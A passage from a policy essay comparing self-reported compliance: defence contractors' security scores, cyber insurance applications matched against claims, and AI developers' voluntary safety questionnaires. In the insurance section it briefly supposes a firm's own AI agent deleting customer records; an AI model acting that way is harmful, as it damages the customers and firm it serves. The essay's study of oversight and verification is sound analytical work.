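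A government department doesn't lose a contract if it reports a low score. It may fear embarrassment or awkward questions from ministers, but it lacks the profit motive present in the MORSECORP case. Large gaps between departments' own scores and assessors' findings therefore make it more plausible that firms, too, can overrate themselves without intending to cheat.

### Misunderstanding, optimism and deceit

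A falsely high score can come from misunderstanding the question, optimism about the firm or deceit. All three can produce the same answers on a form, so a supervisor needs other evidence to tell them apart.

The machine shop's manager misunderstood the login requirement and thought that covering remote staff was enough. If such mistakes are common, errors should cluster on the most confusingly worded requirements, and some should lower the firm's score, because a confused manager will sometimes deduct points unnecessarily. A researcher could also ask 100 managers to score an imaginary network from the same description. None of them would gain from a high score, so wrong answers would mostly come from misreading the rules.

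An optimistic manager understands the rule and assumes that the firm follows it. They may count a project as finished when it is due next month, or trust that the IT contractor installs updates on time. These errors should nearly all raise the score, and should be largest where the firm has no test records. One way to detect them is to have the manager score the firm again and attach evidence to each answer. If the score drops from 104 to 90 and nobody has explained the rules again in the meantime, the manager was probably optimistic.

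Deceit requires that someone knew the answer was false. The best evidence is a dated record, such as a draft with a lower score or an email about what to tell the customer. Across many firms, a supervisor could look for scores that bunch just above a number that buyers demand, or that jump before a bid without any spending on security. Such patterns can justify a closer look, but they don't prove what anyone at a particular firm knew. (The section on how the questions changed what firms did works out when misreporting pays.)

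MORSECORP's admissions don't establish what its staff believed in January 2021. Misreading a few definitions can't plausibly explain a 246-point error. Someone may have filled in the form without checking anything, an extreme case of optimism, or may have known that the score was false. The period after July 2022 is easier to judge, because the company had been told that its score was −142 and still kept the 104 in the database. Neither confusion about the rules nor a hopeful guess explains that well.

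The law doesn't always require prosecutors to distinguish optimism from deceit. Under the False Claims Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it recklessly disregards the truth, so a manager who signs without checking can create liability, as a liar can. The difference still matters to a supervisor because each problem needs a different remedy. Clearer wording helps managers who are confused but won't stop dishonest ones. Asking for evidence with each answer should help with optimism, while deceit requires penalties and people inside the firm who are willing to report it.

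It will be harder to recognise when a respondent has misunderstood a question on an AI questionnaire. The defence requirements are specific enough that an assessor can usually tell when an answer is wrong, which is seldom possible with a term as vague as the insurance form's "direct consumer impact".

### Outside certification and its suspension

The Defense Department designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet the requirements. It announced a first version in 2019 and, after complaints about cost and complexity, finalised a simpler one in 2024. Level 1 requires only basic precautions from firms with less sensitive contract information. Level 2 applies the NIST list to firms that hold controlled unclassified information. Level 3 adds controls and a government-led assessment for the programmes most likely to attract sophisticated attackers.

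In Phase I, which began on 10 November 2025, contractors could still meet the new terms by assessing themselves. In Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside organisation before competing for work. The organisation's assessors would read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. Certificates would generally last three years. Phase III was to introduce the Level 3 reviews in November 2027, and Phase IV was to extend the scheme to all covered contracts a year later.

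The department suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), was issued by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department kept the Phase I self-assessments "firmly in place" and promised some government-led assessments in the meantime. Officials also told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

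The department's main reason was the cost to small firms. It had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on an initial Level 2 assessment, roughly $31,000 on the assessors and the rest on preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to about $594,000. There was also a shortage of assessors. CSIS reports that by late 2025 there were only 92 approved organisations and 633 certified assessors, and the Government Accountability Office warned that the department hadn't shown that they could meet demand.

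Most of the difference between $102,000 and $594,000 is the cost of putting the NIST controls in place, not the cost of assessment. The department left that cost out, which is reasonable because contractors holding sensitive information have had to have the controls in place since 2017. If a firm has been reporting a score near 110 and now needs several hundred thousand dollars' worth of new systems to pass, its score was wrong. The same can't be said of a newcomer to defence work or a firm that honestly reported a low score. Large contractors have also pressed small suppliers that don't currently handle sensitive information to meet Level 2, and those suppliers have a fair complaint.

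Contractors' comments suggest that the controls are a large part of the expense. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on a Federal News Network investigation, reports that internal summaries covered 997 responses to the department's request for information, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information to protect. Some also objected to the assessors' fees.

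One possible remedy is a $50 million grant programme for assessment costs, proposed for the 2027 defence bill, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. At $31,000 per assessment, that would pay the assessors' fees for about 1,600 small firms.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that more than half of those who responded to it supported the pause. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Davies also wants a scheme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, since a firm can replace half its network in that time. But self-assessments also go out of date, and MORSECORP's self-assessed score of 104 stayed in the database for 29 months. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen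 it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

In a list of questions published by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department also asked contractors whether self-assessments had improved their security or they did them "only for compliance purposes". It's a good question, but awkward for a contractor to answer candidly to its largest customer.

By late October, the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of them by 30 October.

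Contractors must still certify their own compliance during the pause. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that the pause may increase contractors' exposure to fraud claims, because the government will scrutinize their self-reported compliance more closely. An outside assessor might have caught a false score of 104 before the firm used it to win a contract. Without outside assessments, the government will more often depend on someone like MORSECORP's head of security to learn that a score was false after awarding the contract.

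## Cyber insurance forms compared with claims

Defence assessors can establish that a contractor's security score is too high, but their visits don't show whether low-scoring firms suffer more break-ins. Insurers are better placed to find out. They ask firms about their security before selling them cover against cyberattacks, and can compare the answers with the successful attacks that many of those firms later report. Insurers have less power than supervisors because they can raise their prices or refuse to sell cover, but can't order a firm to fix anything.

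### What the forms ask

A firm usually applies for cyber insurance by filling in a proposal form. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined 24 forms from British and American insurers and brokers, dating from 2008 to 2016. Typical questions covered the firm's annual revenue, the kinds of sensitive data it held, its technology suppliers, and recent incidents, such as a network outage of more than 24 hours in the past five years.

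The researchers compared the questions about security controls with the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 and a ranked list of 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). Of the 24 forms, 23 asked about protection from malicious software, 22 about legal compliance, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. None asked for an inventory of the applicant's devices or software, the top two items on the CIS list. The imaginary machine shop in the previous section lost 13 points over a server its manager had left out, and a form that doesn't ask for an inventory gives a manager little reason to check for missing devices.

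Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers may ask most about the controls that reduce the losses they pay for. A good backup, for example, shortens the interruption that the insurer has to compensate, even though it doesn't keep an attacker out. Insurers may also leave technical details for a later interview or audit. The researchers also matched questions strictly, so a question about seven-character passwords didn't count towards a CIS item that calls for 14 characters. The counts therefore probably make the forms look somewhat worse than they were. Still, a supervisor who copied a form would also copy the insurer's priorities, and supervisors care about some losses that no policy covers.

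### Matching answers with claims

Insurers became more demanding after 2019, as ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, grew more frequent and more costly. They became more likely to refuse cover to firms that lacked any of 12 controls. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had clients' answers about these controls and claims records, so it could test how much the controls mattered.

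Marsh McLennan's 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matches the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims file also includes events that clients reported but that caused no insured loss. The respondents were customers in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*. Marsh McLennan reports that 9.6% of firms had an event during the year but does not give the number of firms.

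For each question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength" by dividing the share of firms answering "no" that had an event by the share of firms answering "yes" that had one. If 10% of firms without a control had an event, compared with 5% of firms with it, the signal strength would be 2. A value below 1 means that events were more common among firms with the control.

The table gives five of the questions. In its last two columns, each "no" counts as a warning. These columns are calculated from Marsh McLennan's figures, assuming that the 9.6% rate applies to the firms answering every question.

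| Question, shortened | Answered yes | Signal strength | Sensitivity of a "no" | Specificity of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your tools enforce and reapply secure settings? | 96% | 5.58 | 19% | 98% |
| Do you centrally manage administrator rights on each computer? | 35% | 2.92 | 84% | 37% |
| Do you run advanced security software on computers? | 82% | 2.23 | 33% | 84% |
| Is your target for fixing high-severity flaws seven days or less? | 24% | 2.19 | 87% | 25% |
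| Do you send staff test phishing emails at least once a year? | 89% | 1.76 | 18% | 90% |

The first question is about system hardening, which means setting up computers to give attackers fewer ways in. This question has by far the highest signal strength. Among 1,000 firms, 40 would answer no, and about 18 of those (45%) would have an event, compared with 8% of the rest, so a "no" is a serious warning. But 78 of the 96 firms with an event would have answered yes, and an insurer that relied on this question alone would miss them.

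By contrast, the question about seven-day fixes would flag 87% of the firms that had an event, but also three-quarters of the firms that didn't. It also covers only whether a firm has a target, so a firm that sets one and misses it every week can truthfully answer yes.

The hardening figure may be based on very few firms. If the sample contained 500, only 20 would have answered no, and about nine of those would have had an event. With so few firms, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

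Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a phone code or similar at login, was a surprisingly weak predictor of fewer events. Requiring it for all remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25. The figure was 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data, so firms that answered yes to either question had slightly more events than firms that answered no. Answering yes to all three questions was a stronger signal, at 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps when a firm uses it broadly.

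That is plausible, but gaps in MFA coverage can't be the whole explanation. A firm that protects only its administrators' accounts should still be a little safer than one that protects nothing. Given the published figures, firms that protected those accounts but left gaps elsewhere almost certainly had more events than firms that didn't protect them at all. Some of the partly protected firms may have been larger and more attractive targets, or may have adopted MFA after an earlier attack.

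### Asking how much a control covers

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 with answers from thousands of organisations. Firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). If 100 of every 1,000 firms without drills had such an event, 87 of every 1,000 firms with drills would. An insurer with thousands of clients might well adjust its prices for that difference, but the answer about drills is little help in judging any one client.

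The more useful results concern how widely a firm has deployed a control. Endpoint detection software watches laptops and workstations for signs of an attack, and each additional 25% of machines covered was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If those drops multiply, a firm with full coverage is about 27% less likely to have a breach than one with a quarter of its machines covered (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Both could tick "yes" on a form that asked only whether they used the software. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that firms also did better when they let the software block suspicious activity.

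One reason to ask about the coverage of controls is that nearly all firms now have the basic ones, so a "yes" no longer distinguishes a firm from others. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that the share of firms with endpoint detection rose from 82% in the 2023 study to 91% in 2025, and that MFA was close to universal. Insurers demanded these controls, so some of the increase presumably came from firms that did the minimum to get a policy.

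Coverage also matters because an attacker can choose where to get in. A firm that protects 90% of its 2,000 laptops leaves 200 unprotected. This may help to explain why MFA looks so much more effective in studies of single accounts. Microsoft researchers found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%, far more than the effect Marsh McLennan measured for whole organisations. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 academic and industry studies, including both of these, and concluded that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

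An examiner can check a coverage figure, too, by comparing the firm's list of laptops with the software's list, though this requires the inventory that none of the 24 proposal forms asked for. But a control with high coverage can be weak. A firm might use MFA on every account but send the codes by text message, which attackers routinely get around, according to a 2026 note published by the NAIC. Marsh McLennan found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds.

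### Why the claims don't settle the question

Marsh McLennan tested each control separately in 2023, so any single result may partly reflect a firm's other precautions. Woods and Seymour cite another company's data, in which 69% of firms with MFA paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of firms without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so firms that have it are probably better prepared in general, and that preparation may also explain some of MFA's apparent effect on claims. Differences between industries also make the results harder to interpret. In the 2023 data, 18.8% of educational institutions had an event, about twice the overall rate, and they also lagged in adopting several controls.

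The firms in a broker's files are also an unusual group. Insurers turn away some applicants with poor answers, and those they accept despite a "no" may have other defences that persuaded the underwriter. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to insurance regulators, points out that insurers who discover a dangerous technology stop covering firms that use it or require extra protection. The technology then looks less dangerous in later claims, although it is no safer.

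Judging from the published account, nobody verified most of the answers. False answers usually make an effective control look less effective. Suppose a control halves the chance of an event, from 10% to 5%, but one in five firms that claim to have it do not. Firms answering "yes" then have an event rate of 6%, and the signal strength falls from 2 to about 1.7. If many firms overstated their use of MFA, as some defence contractors overstated their scores, that could partly explain its weak results.

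Claims are also an incomplete record of attacks. A firm may not report a small incident because the payout wouldn't make up for the damage to its reputation, and it can't report an attack it never noticed. Marsh McLennan reduces this problem by also counting events that caused no insured loss, but it still learns of those only when the client contacts it.

Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the answers and claims are private. Marsh McLennan also earns money by advising clients on security and arranging their insurance, so it benefits if they believe that better answers lead to fewer claims. The results may still be right, and two of them don't obviously serve that interest. Hardening, the highest-rated control, is mostly patient work by a firm's own IT staff, and the study reported a poor result for MFA at a time when most insurers were insisting on it. Woods and Seymour make a similar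 point about industry studies in general, although they have their own interest through ties to the cyber insurer Coalition.

### Evidence from surveys and outside scans

In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can link more security spending, or more software updates, with more break-ins. This happens when the firms that spend most are also the ones attackers most want to reach. Studies that account for this do find that security matters, especially when they combine several measures of it. But Woods and Böhme concluded that the evidence was not yet a usable guide to which particular controls reduce harm. Woods was more optimistic three years later, after insurers and brokers had published studies based on claims.

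An Israeli government survey shows how much the method matters. The state required the 2,500 selected firms to respond, and 81% did. Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed 993 of the responding firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* and at first found that firms with more controls had more incidents. Since many firms add controls after an attack, the incidents may have led to the controls.

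To get around this, the researchers used a government security directive from June 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents in the survey. Firms that had fully implemented it reported an average of 15.8 controls out of 20, and 42% of them had dealt with an attack in the past year. The other firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had dealt with an attack. The researchers then used these differences to estimate the effect of controls, adjusting for firm size, industry and internet use. This reversed the sign of the estimate, so that more controls were now associated with fewer incidents. For large firms with online sales and cloud services, they estimated that adopting six basic controls reduced the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

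This is better evidence of cause than Marsh McLennan's, and it doesn't come from a company that sells insurance. It still relies on firms' own answers, and its incidents include failed attacks that a firm had to handle. The directive is also an imperfect way to isolate the controls' effect, because one extra control seems too little to explain a seven-point drop in incidents. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance may be careful in ways the 20 questions don't cover, and the method would count the effect of that care as an effect of the controls.

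Insurers can avoid relying on self-reported answers by scanning a firm's systems from the internet. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compared such scans with claims for over 62,000 companies, according to Bitsight's *Gallagher Re's Scanning the Horizon*. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) reports that the fifth of companies with the weakest controls were almost seven times more likely to claim than the fifth with the strongest. But a scan can't detect most of what happens inside a firm, such as whether staff rehearse for a breach. Bitsight, which sells scans, and Gallagher Re also have commercial reasons to like the result.

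The scan results reflect a company's size as well as its security. Gallagher Re found that a company's number of internet addresses was a strong predictor of claims. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour describe, size alone explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security measures explained another 3%. A supervisor who ignored size could easily mistake a large, careful firm for a careless one.

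A good predictor may also have nothing to do with a firm's defences. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reports that several measures taken from a firm's customer reviews were significantly related to its cyber risk. An insurer can use these measures to set a price, but better reviews are unlikely to stop a hacker, and a supervisor who wants fewer incidents needs to know what a firm should change.

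### Travelers and the login that covered only a firewall

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in March 2022. It disclosed that attackers had broken in with an administrator's password in December 2020, and said it had since improved its security. On the application, ICS answered yes when asked whether it required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". It gave the same answer about administrators' access to its computers and servers on a separate attestation, and its president signed both documents.

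The $1 million policy began on 4 April, and ransomware hit ICS's servers in May. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving the network. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy, arguing that it would never have sold the policy had it known this.

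Within two months, ICS joined its insurer in asking the court to declare the policy void from the start, and each side agreed to pay its own legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2022). No judge or jury decided whether the answers were false, or whether anyone at ICS knew they were.

A trial might have been close. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, which the law firm Taft wrote before the case ended, notes that the application question never mentioned servers. The attestation did, but Taft argues that a password plus a badge for the server room could count as two factors. ICS had also certified its answers only to the best of its representative's knowledge and belief, so Taft argues that under Illinois law Travelers would have had to prove the representative knew the answers were false.

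That last point gives firms an incentive not to check. Someone who checks every server and finds one without MFA can no longer sign honestly, but could have done so without looking. An insurer that wants the president to check would do better to ask for the results, such as a dated list of servers showing which ones require MFA.

As with other attestations, the threat of losing cover may lead a firm to check its answer or merely to have a lawyer qualify it. Some firms will probably also fix a gap so they can answer yes. Lawton (2022) suggested in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* that the case could change how underwriters treat such answers. But firms don't seem to lose cover entirely very often. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that clients reported fell within their policies.

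The main weakness of this kind of check is its timing, since Travelers compared the answers with the servers only after ICS had been attacked. If about one firm in ten has an event each year, as in Marsh McLennan's data, the other nine can give false answers that year without being investigated. Cancelling a policy also doesn't repair the damage. The agreement removed cover for claims by "any person or entity", so a customer harmed by the attack could have lost a source of compensation because of an answer the customer never saw.

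### AI agents and cyber claims

The cyber studies offer little direct evidence about AI. None of Marsh McLennan's 12 control areas in 2023 specifically covers AI systems. Woods and Seymour also note that none of the controls they reviewed would stop someone from faking a video of a company's chief executive, which doesn't require breaking into its network.

By June 2026, the broker Willis had listed the "amplifying effects" of AI among the forces shaping cyber losses, according to Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware and Third-Party Vendors Drive Highest Cyber Insurance Losses, Willis Report Finds* (2026). That category is too broad to test an application question about AI agents against claims. A criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and a firm's own agent that deletes customer records could both cause an insured loss, but only the second loss depends on how the firm controls its agents.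 An insurer would have to record the two separately to compare applicants' answers with claims. It is unclear how many insurers now ask applicants about AI agents, or how many claims those agents have caused.

The results on coverage suggest how to word such a question. If the insurer asks "Does a person approve payments made by your AI agents?", nearly every firm will soon give the same answer. Asking "What share of those payments, by value, did a person approve last month?" gives the insurer a number to compare with the payment log. The insurer should interpret the first year's results carefully. The firms with the strictest controls on AI agents may have more claims than others, because they use the most agents or have already had an accident with one.

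## Voluntary questionnaires answered by AI developers

A company that gives false answers on a cyber insurance form may lose its cover. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, risk much less by giving false answers to most safety questionnaires. They take part voluntarily, apart from some legal duties to report, and usually nobody checks their answers. But they publish their replies, so outsiders can study them far more easily than bank examinations or insurers' claim files.

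### The Hiroshima Process framework

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, then wrote a questionnaire to monitor how organisations apply the code. It opened the questionnaire in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The questionnaire's seven sections cover identifying risks, managing them, public reporting, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

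The first version of the HAIP questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and no page limit. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described their practices as a whole, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists 10 pages from Anthropic, 28 from Google, 30 from OpenAI and 60 from Microsoft. A reader comparing the four companies on a single point may find a paragraph from one and only a link from another.

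The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in May 2026, replacing many of the earlier version's open questions with tick-boxes. An organisation now ticks the methods it uses to find risks before and after release. The options include public benchmarks, incident reports, and internal or independent "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The framework still has some narrative questions, including a good one about who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. A new question covers controls on AI agents, such as human approval for sensitive actions, and the possible answers include "Not currently implemented".

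The new tick-boxes can hide large differences. A developer that hired two outside testers for a week and one that hired a hundred for several months can both tick "independent third-party red teaming".

The OECD had help from the industry. Microsoft says it contributed to the informal task force that developed version 2.0, IT Brief Australia reports. Respondents can point out questions that make no sense in practice, though they can also steer a form away from questions they would rather not answer. (There is no sign that Microsoft did.)

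The OECD asks organisations how they use incident reports and whether they record what they did in response. A respondent can answer fully without disclosing any incidents, as on the insurance regulators' AI form.

### Who filed and who checks

Thirty-five organisations had filed reports in the latest round by 30 November 2026, up from 25 in the first round. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and apparently Google. Most of the others use AI or build products on it. The OECD also lists the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

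Meta and xAI filed in neither round. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 (OECD, 2026), but none of the three had filed by the end of November. They could still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek seem to be ineligible, since an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

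The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. As with the manufacturer that Travelers sued, this wording protects a signer who didn't check carefully. The OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify reports before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

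This limits what anyone can learn from *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), the OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports. Its summary concludes that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tend to be more advanced. That is quite plausible, but larger firms also have more lawyers and policy staff to write the answers, and without verification the OECD can't tell whether these firms manage risks better or just describe their work better. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes part of the wide variation in the answers to the unstructured form.

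Bogen and colleagues also surveyed 110 people, including researchers, developers and policymakers, and interviewed some of those involved. They found that filling in the form had internal benefits. For companies with mature processes, it can help different teams coordinate. But they also found that people were unsure who the reports were for, and they called for stronger verification. In earlier interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, participating organisations objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Their reluctance is understandable, and scores would encourage companies to write for the scorer, but without scores a vague report gets the same recognition as a precise one.

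### Three answers to the same question

In the first round, the OECD asked developers how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. Because the question was open-ended, the 2025 answers reveal more than ticked boxes would. The table sorts the contents of three answers into facts that an outsider could check, descriptions of a process, and statements of what the company might do. Google's row also draws on its answer about how it identifies risks, and Anthropic's row also draws on the web page it refers readers to.

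| Developer | Checkable facts | Description of process | Intentions and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o; two named labs tested o1 | Uses people and automated tools for red teaming, and considers the results when reviewing a model | May repeat red teaming periodically or after changes |
| Google | Takes part in public hacking events such as DEF CON | Tests models for risks such as self-proliferation, cyberattack skills and persuasion | May test more often, or use more outside evaluators |
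| Anthropic | Holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Does "thorough testing" before release, and tests policy topics with outside experts | None |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the most facts, and it links to the models' system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests. A reader can look up the number of testers there, but that number measures effort. A supervisor would also want to know which dangers the hundred testers found, and which of those dangers OpenAI had fixed by the release date.

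Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags a model that may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next test. The design is sensible, but the answer gives neither the threshold nor any model's result, so a reader can't tell how close Google's models were to it. Elsewhere Google writes that outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, and that some worked on them full-time. Google doesn't name the groups, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask.

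Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's online Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers. The Hub's *Voluntary commitments* page, for example, lists several kinds of testing. Using one site saves effort and makes updates easier, but Anthropic can edit the page after filing the report, so the OECD's dated copy doesn't preserve what the company told readers there in April 2025. A supervisor who wants to compare this year's answer with last year's should require the text itself rather than a link.

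### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators. Most of the evidence was public, and the institute sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps.

The survey has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the company's internal use of its models, and nine about its safety practices and teams. Companies can skip any question, and the institute publishes the replies in full. This year the institute also asked developers to disclose their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, which helps readers judge a developer's claim that a test was independent.

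Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. xAI had taken part before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies had answered for the first time in the previous edition, so the trend in participation is mixed.

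Not answering the survey counts against a company, but not by a fixed amount, because survey engagement is one of ten indicators under information sharing and each expert decides how much weight to give it. Z.ai replied and received a D in that category, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. Still, the five companies that replied have the five highest overall scores, ranging from 0.88 to 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, while the other four range from 0.33 to 0.87. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or the experts may have given better grades where they had more to read, but nine companies are too few to tell.

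The institute's own views also affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could handle its current models carefully and still lose marks for disagreeing with the call.

### Survey answers and public documents

An outsider can check some replies against the companies' published material. The institute asked whether a company's whistleblowing policy protects employees who take a serious concern to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest of three answers. It added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, but didn't mention journalists or civil-society groups. The "Limited" answer had a sub-option for unconditional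 reporting to a regulator, which seems closer to the policy OpenAI described, but a reader who only counted the selected answers would have missed this.

The list of people protected from retaliation is more useful. Anthropic and Meta ticked all six groups, while OpenAI left out former employees. OpenAI's policy is public, so readers can check its answer. Meta publishes only a summary of its policy, so outsiders have to take most of its answers on trust. The index describes Meta's policy as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about Meta.

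Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered that nothing had changed since last year and skipped the rest of the whistleblowing section. This saved time, but it also meant nobody at either company had to reread the old answers one by one.

A reply can also be accurate but cover almost nothing. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked in its previous survey about safeguards for models used inside the company, OpenAI referred to its public framework. Under that framework, models that reach a "Critical" level of capability, or are forecast to reach it, need extra safeguards during development, even if the company never releases them. OpenAI added that it had no models at that level, so these safeguards did not apply to the models its staff were already using. In the 2026 index, the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use begins.

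The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its experts can catch a contradiction between two documents, but they can't find a problem that a company left out of both.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover topics such as a model's training data and its risks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic,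 Mistral and xAI.

Unlike the OECD, the researchers give no credit for an answer with too little information. When they asked how OpenAI acquired the data for its o3 model, OpenAI's report listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores this answer zero. The three categories are so broad that they would fit many of o3's competitors.

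Companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of the decline probably comes from changes in the method. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the new companies, xAI and the image company Midjourney, scored only 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 45. Measuring the real change would require scoring the same companies in both years by the same rules.

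The index measures disclosure, so a developer can earn points for clearly describing a weak safeguard and lose them for not disclosing a strong one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, because the industry has little incentive either way. The companies are also selective about which questionnaires they answer.

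| Developer | Hiroshima report, 2026 round | AI Safety Index survey, 2026 | Own report for the Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Not graded | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Mistral and xAI, which both received an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index, did not complete the questionnaire. If other careless developers also tend not to respond, researchers who study only the completed questionnaires will think the industry is safer than it is.

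### Commitments and later conduct

An answer about a company's policy is useful only while the company keeps the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some replied, in effect, that whether they pause depends on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if other leading companies stopped too, under terms everyone could verify.

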